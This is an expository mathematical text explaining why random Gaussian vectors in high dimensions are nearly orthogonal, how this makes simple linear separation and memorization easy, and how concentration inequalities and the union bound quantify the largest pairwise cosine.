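# Near-Orthogonality of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors and the Linear Separation of Many Points

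## Background: vectors, inner products, hyperplanes and neurons

In a space with many dimensions, two vectors with random coordinates are usually nearly perpendicular, a property called near-orthogonality ("orthogonal" means perpendicular). Many machine learning methods treat data as points in such a space and look for a flat boundary between two groups of them. If the points are nearly perpendicular to one another, a very simple procedure finds that boundary. This section introduces the definitions and the one piece of linear algebra needed to understand why the procedure works and when it stops working.

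### Vectors, lengths and angles

A vector in dimension d is a list of d numbers, called its coordinates. It describes a point, or equally the arrow to that point from the origin, where all coordinates are zero. Data are easy to write as vectors. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, represent a short text document by fixing a dictionary of d words and setting the i-th coordinate to 1 if the i-th word occurs in the document and to 0 if it doesn't. English has more than 100,000 distinct words, so d can be large.

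The inner product of two vectors x and y, written ⟨x, y⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The length of x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of ⟨x, x⟩. Dividing an inner product by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors ranges from −1 when they point in opposite directions to 1 when they point in the same direction, and it is 0 when they are perpendicular. For example, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, −2) are perpendicular because their inner product is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, even though neither lies along a coordinate axis.

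### Random points and "with high probability"

In most of what follows, the random points are standard Gaussian vectors, meaning that each of the d coordinates is an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of such a vector depends only on its length, not its direction (Vershynin, 2025, *High-Dimensional Probability*), so the distribution stays the same under any rotation of the space.

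Theorems about random points rarely hold with certainty, because two points can nearly coincide by chance. Instead they hold "with high probability", meaning that the chance of failure tends to zero as the dimension grows. This is usually written as "probability 1 − o(1)", where o(1) is any quantity that tends to zero. The guarantee can be weak in low dimensions. A failure probability of 1/d, for example, is 20 percent in dimension 5, 1 percent in dimension 100 and 0.01 percent in dimension 10,000.

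A probability guarantee can apply to each point separately or to all points together. The second kind is stronger, since if each point behaves well with probability 99 percent, about ten in a thousand will still be bad on average. The theorem in Daniely (2020), *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, covers all points together. It shows that with probability 1 − o(1), a trained network is correct on every one of its training points.

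### Labels, hyperplanes and margins

Suppose there are n points, x₁ to xₙ, each with a label of +1 or −1. In the document example, +1 might mean "about sports" and −1 "about something else". A theorem may assume that the labels are random or that they are arbitrary. Random labels are fair coin flips, independent of the points. Arbitrary labels can be any labels, including ones that an adversary picks after studying the points.

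A guarantee for random labels is weaker than one for arbitrary labels. Ten points, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labelings. A method that works for 99 percent of these succeeds on random labels with 99 percent probability, but it may fail on ten labelings, and an adversary could choose any of them. Daniely's theorem concerns random labels, while Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) prove results for arbitrary ones in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*.

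A linear classifier uses a hyperplane, the d-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane, to separate the two labels. A weight vector w defines the hyperplane through the origin where ⟨w, x⟩ = 0. The classifier predicts +1 where ⟨w, x⟩ is positive and −1 where it is negative, so it classifies a point x with label y correctly exactly when y⟨w, x⟩ > 0. A nonzero offset b moves the hyperplane away from the origin, to the points where ⟨w, x⟩ + b = 0.

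Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David append a coordinate equal to 1 to every point and make the offset b the matching entry of w. This turns a hyperplane with an offset in dimension d into a hyperplane through the origin in dimension d + 1, so offsets need no separate theory.

Labelled points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the +1 points strictly on one side and all the −1 points strictly on the other. Even three points may not be separable. For example, the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line with labels +1, −1 and +1 are not, because a hyperplane on a line is a single point, and no point has 2 on one side and both 1 and 3 on the other.

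When a separating hyperplane exists, there are usually many. The distance from a point x to the hyperplane is |⟨w, x⟩ + b| / ‖w‖, and the margin is that distance for the nearest of the n points. A hyperplane with a large margin is better because it still separates the points after each of them shifts a little. But as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress, the margin depends on the scale of the points. Multiplying every coordinate by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing the difficulty of the problem. The margin should therefore be judged relative to the lengths of the points.

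### From the weight vector to the Gram matrix

A weight vector has d entries, where d may be very large, but almost all of the detail in those entries is irrelevant to how the classifier behaves on its training points.

Any weight vector w splits into two parts. One part is a combination of the training points, α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, with some numbers α₁ to αₙ as coefficients. The other part, u, is perpendicular to every training point. Now compute the output of the classifier at the point xⱼ:

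⟨w, xⱼ⟩ = α₁⟨x₁, xⱼ⟩ + … + αₙ⟨xₙ, xⱼ⟩ + ⟨u, xⱼ⟩

The last term is zero because u is perpendicular to xⱼ, so u does not affect the output on any training point. The remaining terms contain only the coefficients and the inner products between training points.

The Gram matrix G is the n by n table of those inner products, with ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ in row i and column j. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the points. The n training outputs are the entries of Gα, where α is the list of coefficients. Bach (2020) derives this in *Learning theory from first principles* as part of the representer theorem, a more general result that also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces.

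By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of w is the squared length of the combination plus ‖u‖², so a nonzero u makes w longer without changing the outputs. For a hyperplane through the origin, the margin is the smallest |⟨w, xⱼ⟩| divided by ‖w‖, so dropping a nonzero u from a separating w always increases the margin. The weight vector with the largest margin is therefore a combination of the training points.

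The Gram matrix G therefore determines whether a hyperplane through the origin can separate a set of labelled points. The points are separable exactly when there is a list of numbers α for which each entry of Gα has the same sign as the corresponding label. This condition doesn't use the coordinates directly, so the dimension d matters only through the inner products it allows. The same test works with an offset, which gives each point an extra coordinate of 1 and so adds 1 to every entry of G.

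If the Gram matrix G is invertible, then the equation Gα = y has a solution for every list of labels y, and the resulting classifier outputs each label exactly. *Convergence rates for gradient descent in the training of overparameterized artificial neural networks with piecewise affine activation* (2021) includes a proof that G is invertible precisely when the points are linearly independent, meaning that no point is a combination of the others. For any list of numbers z, the product of z with Gz equals the squared length of z₁x₁ + … + zₙxₙ. If Gz = 0, this length is zero, and for linearly independent points that implies z = 0. Invertibility is a weaker condition than perpendicular points, but solving the equation requires using all of G at once.

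### Three perpendicular points

For perpendicular points there is nothing to solve. Take the two vectors from before and add a third:

x₁ = (1, 2, 2), x₂ = (2, 1, −2), x₃ = (2, −2, 1)

Every pair has inner product 0 and every point has length 3, so the Gram matrix has 9 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Give them the labels +1, −1, −1. Multiply each point by its label and add up the results:

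w = x₁ − x₂ − x₃ = (−3, 3, 3)

The outputs are ⟨w, x₁⟩ = −3 + 6 + 6 = 9, ⟨w, x₂⟩ = −6 + 3 − 6 = −9, and ⟨w, x₃⟩ = −6 − 6 + 3 = −9, so all three have the correct sign.

Nothing depended on the choice of labels. This recipe, the sum rule, uses the labels themselves as the coefficients α, so the output at xⱼ is

yⱼ‖xⱼ‖² + (the sum of yᵢ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ over all the other points i)

For perpendicular points, every term in the bracket is zero, so the output at each point is just that point's own term, yⱼ‖xⱼ‖², which has the sign of the label. The sum rule therefore works for all eight labelings of the three points. The margin is 9 / √27, or about 1.73, for every labeling, while each point has length 3. In general, n perpendicular points of length R have a margin of R/√n under the sum rule, so the margin shrinks as points are added, even in this ideal case.

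The perceptron algorithm, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, finds the same weight vector as the sum rule when the points are perpendicular. It starts from w = 0, finds a point with y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0, adds yx to w, and repeats until no such point is left. Each update raises y⟨w, x⟩ at the chosen point by ‖x‖². If the points are perpendicular, the update doesn't change the output at any other point, so the algorithm stops after one update per point, when w is the sum of yx over all the points.

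The bracket is not zero if we keep the labels +1, −1, −1 but change the points to (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1). These points also have length 3, but every pair now has inner product 8 and cosine 8/9. The sum rule's output at the first point is 9 − 8 − 8 = −7, which has the wrong sign because the other two points' terms outweigh the first point's own term.

The points are still separable without the right angles. The weight vector (−7, 3, 3) gives outputs 5, −5 and −5, all correct. Its margin is 5/√67, about 0.61, which is the largest possible for a hyperplane through the origin on these points. Losing the right angles made the sum rule fail and reduced the best available margin to roughly a third of what it had been. Near-orthogonality makes separation simple and the margin wide, but points can be separable without it.

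### Neurons, networks and memorization

A neuron computes ⟨w, x⟩ + b and applies a fixed activation function ψ to the result. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ + b is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, so it is a linear classifier. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron outputs the larger of 0 and ⟨w, x⟩ + b. Its output is 0 on one side of the hyperplane ⟨w, x⟩ + b = 0 and grows in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane on the other side.

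A two-layer network of width k adds up the outputs of k such neurons, each with its own weight vector, offset and multiplier:

f(x) = a₁ψ(⟨w₁, x⟩ + b₁) + … + aₖψ(⟨wₖ, x⟩ + bₖ)

The k neurons form the hidden layer. Each has d weights, an offset and a multiplier, so the network has k(d + 2) parameters.

A network of three ReLU neurons can separate points that no hyperplane can, such as the earlier points 1, 2 and 3 on a line with labels +1, −1, +1. One neuron computes the larger of 0 and x − 2, and another computes the larger of 0 and 2 − x. Their sum is the distance from x to 2. The third neuron, with weight 0, offset ½ and multiplier −1, subtracts ½ from that sum. The network's outputs at the three points are ½, −½ and ½, which match the labels in sign.

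A network memorizes a set of points if it gives the right output on every one of them, whatever the labels. For labels of ±1, Daniely counts a point x with label y as memorized if y f(x) > 0, the same test as for a linear classifier. Bubeck and colleagues also allow arbitrary real labels, which the network must output exactly. They use an approximate version too, in which the sum of squared errors over all the points is at most ε times the sum of squared labels. If n points have ±1 labels, the squared labels sum to n, and each point with the wrong sign adds at least 1 to the squared error. So at most εn points can have the wrong sign, and none can if ε < 1/n.

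A network that perfectly memorizes coin-flip labels will do no better than chance on new points, because the labels it memorized carry no information about the new ones. Memorization is still worth studying because it measures capacity, the largest number of points a classifier or network of a given size can fit.

The sum rule gives a single weight vector that separates perpendicular nonzero points under any labeling, but d dimensions can hold at most d such points because they are linearly independent. Random points are only nearly perpendicular, and data sets often have far more points than dimensions. Let γ be the largest absolute cosine between two different points, so that γ = 0 when all the points are perpendicular. Two questions remain: how much of the perpendicular case still holds when γ is small but not zero, and what can replace it when the number of points n is far larger than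 d.

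## How large the inner product of two Gaussian vectors is

The sum rule's output at a point is that point's squared length plus or minus its inner product with every other point. So the rule's chance of separating the points depends on how large the inner products are compared with the squared lengths. For standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, both are sums of d random numbers. The terms of the squared length are all positive, while those of the inner product have random signs and mostly cancel.

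### Sums with and without cancellation

Let x and z be independent standard Gaussian vectors in dimension d. Their inner product is x₁z₁ + … + x_d z_d. Since xᵢ and zᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each product xᵢzᵢ has mean 0 × 0 = 0 and variance E[xᵢ²]E[zᵢ²] = 1 × 1 = 1. The d products are independent, so their variances add. The inner product therefore has mean 0, variance d and standard deviation √d.

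The squared length of x is x₁² + … + x_d². Each square has mean 1, so the sum has mean d. Each square has variance 2 (the mean of xᵢ⁴, which is 3, minus the square of the mean of xᵢ², which is 1), so the standard deviation of the sum is √(2d). In dimension 100, the squared length is about 100 and the inner product is typically around 10 in absolute value. Quadrupling the dimension quadruples the squared length but only doubles the typical inner product.

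This depends heavily on the two vectors being independent. Gaunt (2021), in *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal*, also treats the case where matching coordinates have a correlation ρ. The mean of the inner product is then ρd instead of 0. With d = 10,000, a correlation of 0.01 moves the mean by 100, or about one standard deviation.

### Holding one vector fixed

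If z is fixed and only x is random, the inner product x₁z₁ + … + x_d z_d is a sum of independent normal variables with fixed multipliers, so it is exactly normal in every dimension. Its mean is 0 and its variance is z₁² + … + z_d² = ‖z‖², so its standard deviation is ‖z‖.

Vershynin gets the same result from rotation invariance. Rotating the space so that z points along the first axis doesn't change the distribution of x, and the inner product becomes ‖z‖ times the first coordinate of x. For a given z, the distribution of the inner product therefore depends only on z's length.

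When z is random too, the inner product is a mixture of normal distributions with different standard deviations, one for each possible length of z. The mixture is close to a single normal distribution if the length hardly varies.

### The length of a Gaussian vector

The squared length of a standard Gaussian vector in dimension d is d, give or take about √(2d). When s is small compared with d, √(d + s) is about √d + s/(2√d), so a change of √(2d) in the squared length changes the length by about 1/√2, or 0.7, in any dimension. The length is therefore about 10 ± 0.7 in dimension 100, 100 ± 0.7 in dimension 10,000 and 1,000 ± 0.7 in dimension one million.

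Vershynin proves that the length differs from √d by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−ct²), where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d. The bound also holds for non-Gaussian coordinates if they are independent, have mean square 1 and have tails that fall off about as fast as the normal distribution's, although c is smaller when the tails are heavier. Vershynin calls this the thin shell phenomenon, because nearly all of the probability lies in a shell of constant thickness around the sphere of radius √d.

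A high-dimensional Gaussian vector is rarely near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because there is almost no volume near the origin in high dimensions. One of Vershynin's exercises bounds the chance that a standard Gaussian vector lies within distance ε√d of the origin by about (1.65ε)^d. In dimension 100, the chance that the vector has less than half the typical length is at most about 4 in a billion.

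### From the inner product to the cosine

Dividing an inner product of order √d by two lengths of about √d each gives a cosine of order 1/√d. We can make this estimate exact using rotation invariance.

The direction of a Gaussian vector, x/‖x‖, is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, because rotating the space doesn't change its distribution and the uniform distribution is the only one on the sphere with this property. Dividing a vector by its length doesn't change its angles with other vectors, so the cosine of two independent Gaussian vectors has the same distribution as the cosine of two independent uniform points on the sphere. The same argument works for any distribution that is unchanged by rotation, as long as the vectors are never zero. *ABID* (2020), a paper on estimating the dimension of data from angles, includes the example of points in a solid ball.

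We can rotate the sphere so that the second point is the north pole. The cosine is then the height of the first point, which is one of its d coordinates. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same mean, so each has mean 1/d. The cosine also has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is exactly 1/√d. This means that most of the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point we choose as the pole.

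For d = 10,000, the numbers are:

- Each vector has length about 100, give or take 0.7.
- The inner product has a standard deviation of 100, compared with squared lengths of about 10,000.
- The cosine has a standard deviation of 0.01.
- The angle has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, or about 0.57 degrees, around 90 degrees. About 92 percent of pairs are within one degree of perpendicular.

Researchers use this as a baseline for real data. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) works with embeddings, which are vectors that represent pieces of text, in 384 dimensions. The cosine between two independent random directions in that space is typically about 1/√384 ≈ 0.051 in size, so the angle between them is typically within about 2.9 degrees of 90. Three vectors of similar length that nearly sum to zero form pairwise angles of about 120 degrees,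 far outside that range.

By Markov's inequality applied to the squared cosine, the probability that the cosine is at least ε in absolute value is at most 1/(dε²). For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1 percent. The true probability is far smaller, and controlling many pairs at once requires the sharper bounds of the next section.

### The exact distribution of the inner product

The kurtosis of the inner product, its mean fourth power divided by its squared variance, is one measure of how far it is from a normal variable with variance d. Every normal distribution has kurtosis 3. Given z, the inner product is normal with mean 0 and variance ‖z‖², so its mean fourth power is 3‖z‖⁴. The mean of ‖z‖⁴ is d² + 2d, the squared mean of ‖z‖² plus the variance of ‖z‖². The kurtosis is therefore 3(d² + 2d)/d² = 3 + 6/d, which agrees with the formula Gaunt lists. It is 9 in dimension 1, 3.06 in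 dimension 100 and 3.0006 in dimension 10,000.

The moment generating function, which is the mean of exp(λ⟨x, z⟩) for a number λ, describes the whole distribution. Take one coordinate first. Given zᵢ, the product xᵢzᵢ is normal with variance zᵢ², so the mean of exp(λxᵢzᵢ) is exp(λ²zᵢ²/2). Averaging this over zᵢ gives (1 − λ²)^(−1/2). The d coordinates are independent, so their means multiply:

mean of exp(λ⟨x, z⟩) = (1 − λ²)^(−d/2), for λ between −1 and 1

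A normal variable with mean 0 and variance d has moment generating function exp(dλ²/2). The inner product's moment generating function is close to this for small λ, but it is larger for every nonzero λ and becomes infinite as λ approaches 1. Very large inner products are therefore more likely than under a normal distribution, because x and z can both be unusually long.

In dimension 2, Gaunt's general density for the inner product s reduces to ½exp(−|s|). The inner product is then more than three standard deviations from zero with probability 1.4 percent, compared with 0.27 percent for a normal variable.

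Gaunt also writes the inner product as half the difference between two independent squared lengths. To see why, expand the squares in

⟨x, z⟩ = ½‖(x + z)/√2‖² − ½‖(x − z)/√2‖²

The vectors (x + z)/√2 and (x − z)/√2 are independent standard Gaussian vectors. Each has squared length close to d, and the inner product of x and z is half the difference between these squared lengths, so it is small compared with d.

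Statisticians have studied the distribution of the inner product of two Gaussian vectors since the 1930s. Exact tail probabilities for independent vectors involve Bessel and Struve functions. Gaunt and Sutcliffe (2026), in *Closed-form evaluation of the cumulative distribution function and absolute moments*, derived a closed formula that also covers correlated coordinates.

### The exact distribution of the cosine

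The density of the cosine at a value s between −1 and 1 is proportional to

(1 − s²)^((d−3)/2)

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, use this formula to study the angles among many random points. The formula comes from slicing the unit sphere at height s. The slice is a sphere of radius √(1 − s²) with one dimension fewer, so its size is proportional to (1 − s²)^((d−2)/2). Because the surface is tilted, a thin band of fixed height is wider along the surface near the poles, by a factor of 1/√(1 − s²). Multiplying the slice's size by this factor gives the exponent (d − 3)/2.

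In terms of the angle θ, the same formula gives a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which narrows to a peak around 90 degrees as d grows. In the limit, √d times the angle's deviation from 90 degrees, in radians, is a standard normal variable. Cai and colleagues found that the rescaled angle is already very close to normal from about dimension 5. Émile Borel seems to have been the first to notice the normal limit, according to *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010).

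The cosine can't exceed 1, so its tails are lighter than a normal variable's. Its kurtosis is 3d/(d + 2), just below 3 when d is large. The inner product has heavier tails than a normal variable because it also depends on the vectors' lengths.

### Two and three dimensions

In dimension 2, the exponent is −½, so the density of the cosine is highest near −1 and +1. All angles from 0 to 180 degrees are equally likely in the plane, but the cosine changes slowly near 0 and 180 degrees, so many angles near those two values have almost the same cosine. A third of all pairs have an absolute cosine above 0.866.

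In dimension 3, the exponent is 0, so every cosine between −1 and 1 is equally likely. Slices of the sphere get smaller towards the poles, but the tilt of the surface exactly compensates. Dimension 4 is the lowest dimension in which the density peaks at 0.

The mean angle between two independent Gaussian vectors x and y is 90 degrees in every dimension, not only in high dimensions. Replacing x with −x doesn't change its distribution but turns an angle of θ degrees into 180 − θ, so the distribution of the angle is symmetric about 90 degrees. This is true even in one dimension, where the angle is always 0 or 180 degrees.

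The mean angle between two random directions in the plane is often given as π/4, or 45 degrees, as in an earlier version of Vershynin's book. The blog post *The expected angle between two isotropic random vectors* disputes this with a short proof and a simulation of 100,000 pairs, whose average angle was 90 degrees. Vershynin's second edition specifies the "(smaller) angle", which makes 45 degrees correct.

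The two numbers measure different angles. The angle between two directions runs from 0 to 180 degrees, while the angle between two lines is the acute one, at most 90 degrees. In the plane, the acute angle between two random lines is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 degrees, so its mean is 45 degrees. Unlike the mean angle between directions, this mean depends on the dimension, because it measures how far a typical pair is from perpendicular.

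| Dimension d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Mean angle between directions | Standard deviation of that angle | Mean acute angle between lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 90° | 52° | 45° |
| 3 | 0.58 | 90° | 39° | 57.3° |
| 10 | 0.32 | 90° | 19° | 74.6° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90° | 5.8° | 85.4° |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 90° | 0.57° | 89.5° |

Near-orthogonality therefore depends on how little the angles vary around 90 degrees, and their spread shrinks slowly as the dimension grows. Halving the spread takes about four times as many dimensions, and reducing the standard deviation of the angle to one degree takes about 3,300 dimensions.

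## Bounds that hold for all pairs at once

A set of n points has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and γ is the largest absolute cosine among them. A thousand points have 499,500 pairs, so a cosine so large that only one pair in a thousand reaches it will still occur in about 500 pairs. The typical absolute cosine, about 1/√d, is therefore a poor guide to γ. The standard argument bounds the probability that a single pair has a large absolute cosine, then multiplies by the number of pairs to bound the probability that any pair does.

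### The union bound and the variance

The multiplication is valid because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). Vershynin proves this by counting the events that happen. Whenever at least one happens, the count is at least 1, so the probability that at least one happens is at most the average count, which is the sum of the probabilities. The events need not be independent, which matters here because different pairs can share points.

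For 1,000 points and a total failure probability of 1 percent, each pair can fail with probability at most 0.01/499,500, or about 2 in 100 million. So ε must be large enough that a single cosine exceeds it with at most that probability.

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance σ² of a random variable, and bounds the probability that the variable lies at distance t or more from its mean by σ²/t². For the cosine, with variance 1/d, this is the bound 1/(dε²) from the previous section. In dimension 10,000, the bound falls to 2 in 100 million only at ε ≈ 71, far above the largest possible cosine, 1. Guaranteeing with 99 percent probability that all 1,000 points have pairwise cosines below 0.061 takes about 14 billion dimensions with Chebyshev's inequality, though we will see that 10,000 are enough.

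The variance alone cannot give a better bound. A random variable that equals 0 with probability 99 percent, and 0.1 or −0.1 with probability 0.5 percent each, has variance 0.0001, the same as the cosine in dimension 10,000. Its absolute value reaches 0.1 exactly as often as Chebyshev's inequality allows. If cosines behaved like this, about 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs would have an absolute cosine of 0.1. Ruling this out requires more information about the distribution than its variance.

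The mean fourth power of the cosine, 3/(d(d+2)), gives a bound of 3/(d(d+2)ε⁴). At ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, this is 0.03 percent instead of Chebyshev's 1 percent, but that is still far too large for half a million pairs. Higher powers give even smaller bounds, and an exponential function combines all the powers at once.

### Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential variables

A random variable X is sub-Gaussian if its tails fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. Writing P for probability, this means that for some constant c > 0 and every t ≥ 0,

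P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−ct²)

A random variable X is sub-Gaussian if P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−ct²) for some constant c > 0 and all t ≥ 0, and sub-exponential if the weaker bound 2exp(−ct) holds. Normal variables and all bounded variables are sub-Gaussian. The square of a standard normal variable x is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian, because x² ≥ t means |x| ≥ √t, which has probability roughly exp(−t/2).

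The inner product is a sum of d products xᵢzᵢ, and a product of two independent standard normal variables is also sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. Since |xz| is at most (x² + z²)/2, and x² + z² exceeds 2t with probability exactly exp(−t), we have P(|xz| ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t). This bound can't be improved to exp(−ct²), because |xz| ≥ t whenever both factors are at least √t in absolute value, which happens with probability about exp(−t), up to a factor of order 1/t. Vershynin uses the same inequality to show that any product of two sub-Gaussian variables is sub-exponential, even if they are dependent.

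Bernstein's inequality bounds a sum of independent sub-exponential variables with mean 0. For our d products it becomes

P(|⟨x, z⟩| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−c · min(t²/d, t))

where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d. The bound has two regimes. Up to t = d, the smaller term is t²/d, and the tail looks like that of a normal variable with variance of order d, as the central limit theorem would suggest. Beyond t = d, the smaller term is t, and the tail is only exponential. Some exponential tail is unavoidable, since a single product already has one. Vershynin finds it surprising that adding up many terms makes this part of the tail no worse than it is for one term.

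In high dimension, the exponential regime begins far out in the tail. It starts where the inner product is as large as the squared lengths, at √d standard deviations, which is 1.4 in dimension 2 and 100 in dimension 10,000.

### An explicit bound for the inner product

This form of Bernstein's inequality doesn't give numerical bounds because the constant c is unspecified. The exact moment generating function from the previous section gives a version with explicit constants.

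Take any λ between 0 and 1. The inner product is at least t exactly when exp(λ⟨x, z⟩) is at least exp(λt), so Markov's inequality gives

P(⟨x, z⟩ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) · (1 − λ²)^(−d/2)

Expanding the logarithm as a series shows that −ln(1 − λ²) is at most λ²/(1 − λ²), which is at most λ²/(1 − λ). The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(−λt + dλ²/(2(1 − λ))). Now choose λ = t/(d + t), so that 1 − λ = d/(d + t). The exponent becomes −t²/(d + t) + t²/(2(d + t)), and so

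P(⟨x, z⟩ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2(d + t)))

When t is much smaller than d, the bound is close to exp(−t²/(2d)), which has the right exponent for a normal variable with variance d. When t is much larger than d, it is close to exp(−t/2).

The exponential moment method, which Sergei Bernstein pioneered, applies Markov's inequality to an exponential and then chooses the best λ. The resulting bounds are often called Chernoff bounds. Applying Markov's inequality to a square instead gives Chebyshev's inequality.

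### Two routes to the cosine

The inequality above bounds the inner product, so to bound the cosine we can bound the lengths separately and divide. The exponential moment method also shows that ‖x‖² falls below (1 − η)d with probability at most exp(−dη²/4). For n = 1,000 and d = 10,000, all squared lengths exceed 9,320 with probability 99 percent, and all inner products are below 626 in absolute value with probability 99 percent. So with probability at least 98 percent, every absolute cosine is below 626/9,320, or about 0.067.

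A shorter route holds one vector fixed, so that its length never enters. After the same rotation as in the previous section, which puts z on the first axis, the cosine is x₁/‖x‖. Let r be the length of the remaining d − 1 coordinates of x. Squaring and rearranging, the cosine is at least ε exactly when

x₁ ≥ sr, where s = ε/√(1 − ε²)

The coordinate x₁ is independent of r. For a fixed r, a standard normal variable exceeds sr with probability at most ½exp(−s²r²/2). Averaging this over r takes one factor of (1 + s²)^(−1/2) for each of the d − 1 coordinates, and since 1 + s² = 1/(1 − ε²), the result is ½(1 − ε²)^((d−1)/2). Negative cosines are equally likely, so we double it:

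P(|cosine| ≥ ε) ≤ (1 − ε²)^((d−1)/2) ≤ 2exp(−dε²/2)

Vershynin's proof follows these steps with slightly looser constants. Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024) showed in *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* that the factor 2 is unnecessary from dimension 3 upwards. Their theorem covers cosines and, more generally, any function on the sphere that changes no faster than the distance between points.

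For n = 1,000 and d = 10,000, this route gives a bound of 0.061 with 99 percent probability, compared with 0.067 and 98 percent from bounding the inner products and lengths separately. However, it depends on rotation invariance. Bernstein's inequality needs only independent coordinates with light enough tails, so it covers data without that symmetry. It also bounds the inner products themselves, which appear in the output of the sum rule.

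### Every pair at once

We can now combine the single-pair bound with the union bound. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so some pair has an absolute cosine of at least ε with probability at most n²exp(−dε²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the main result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of different points satisfies

|cosine| ≤ √((4 ln n + 2 ln(1/δ))/d)

For n = 1,000, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 27.6 + 9.2 = 36.8 and the bound is 0.061. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, has 50,000 training images of dimension 3,072. For that many Gaussian points in that dimension, with the same δ, the bound is 0.131, even though there are 1.25 billion pairs.

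The bound depends on the number of points and the failure probability only through logarithms. Doubling the first set to 2,000 points raises the bound from 0.061 to 0.063, and cutting its failure probability from 1 percent to one in a million raises it to 0.074. The dimension matters much more, since quadrupling it halves the bound.

### How tight the bound is

Overlap between events often makes the union bound very loose, but here the bound is nearly tight because any two of the cosines are independent, even when their pairs share a point. Given x₁, the directions of x₂ and x₃ are independent and uniform, so the cosine of x₁ and x₂ is independent of the cosine of x₁ and x₃. Three cosines can be dependent, because if x₁ is very close in direction to both x₂ and x₃, then x₂ and x₃ must be close in direction to each other.

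Pairwise independence of the events is enough for a lower bound. If the single-pair probabilities add up to s, the chance that at least one pair exceeds ε lies between s − s²/2 and s. For s = 1 percent, the chance is between 0.995 and 1 percent.

The slack comes instead from the single-pair estimate 2exp(−dε²/2), which omits a factor of order 1/(ε√d). At six standard deviations, the estimate is about 16 times too large. The true chance that some pair among the 1,000 points exceeds 0.061 is about 0.06 percent.

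Cai and colleagues found the exact limit. If n and d both grow, with ln n much smaller than √d, then

d × (largest cosine)² − 4 ln n + ln ln n

converges to a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on n or d. The largest cosine is therefore close to √(4 ln n/d), the same leading term as in the union bound. Their law concerns the largest cosine with its sign. Counting large negative cosines as well doubles the number of chances, and gives these approximate values for the largest absolute cosine γ:

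| | n = 1,000, d = 10,000 | n = 50,000, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 499,500 | 1.25 billion |
| Standard deviation of one cosine | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Median of γ | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| √(4 ln n/d) | 0.053 | 0.119 |
| Level that γ exceeds with probability 1 percent | 0.056 | 0.123 |
| Union bound for δ = 1 percent | 0.061 | 0.131 |
| Dimension that Chebyshev's inequality would require for the same guarantee | 14 billion | 7 trillion |

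So the union bound overshoots the true 1 percent level by less than 10 percent in both cases. The value of γ also varies little between random sets. In the smaller set, γ is about 0.048 half the time and almost never above 0.056.

Near-orthogonality fails when the number of points n is exponential in the dimension d. Cai and colleagues showed that if (ln n)/d tends to a constant β, the largest cosine tends to √(1 − exp(−4β)) instead of 0. With 22,000 points in dimension 100, β is about 0.1 and the largest cosine is about 0.57. If ln n grows faster than d, the smallest angle between two points shrinks to 0. Statisticians know this effect as spurious correlation. Cai and colleagues calculate that with 50 variables and 30 observations of each, a correlation as large as 0.615 can arise by chance.

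### Exponentially many nearly orthogonal vectors

We can also turn the bound around and fix ε instead of n. The union bound n²exp(−dε²/2) stays below 1 as long as n is less than

exp(dε²/4)

For ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, this is exp(25), or about 70 billion. That many vectors can have pairwise angles between 84.3 and 95.7 degrees, although at most 10,000 can be exactly perpendicular to one another. With the sharper constant of Aubrun and colleagues, the pairwise angles of that many random vectors all fall in this range with probability at least one half. With a tenth as many vectors, the probability is at least 99 percent.

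The limit law confirms that this count is right for random vectors. Solving √(1 − exp(−4β)) = ε gives β = −¼ ln(1 − ε²), which is close to ε²/4 for small ε. So a random set much larger than exp(dε²/4) almost certainly contains a pair with a cosine above ε.

The count grows exponentially with dimension, but the exponent contains ε², so the count can be small when ε is small. For ε = 0.05 in dimension 10,000, the count drops from 70 billion to about 520, far fewer than the 10,000 perpendicular vectors along the coordinate axes. Random vectors outnumber the axes only when ε exceeds √(4 ln d/d), which is about 0.061 in dimension 10,000. For ε = 0.01, this requires more than about 530,000 dimensions.

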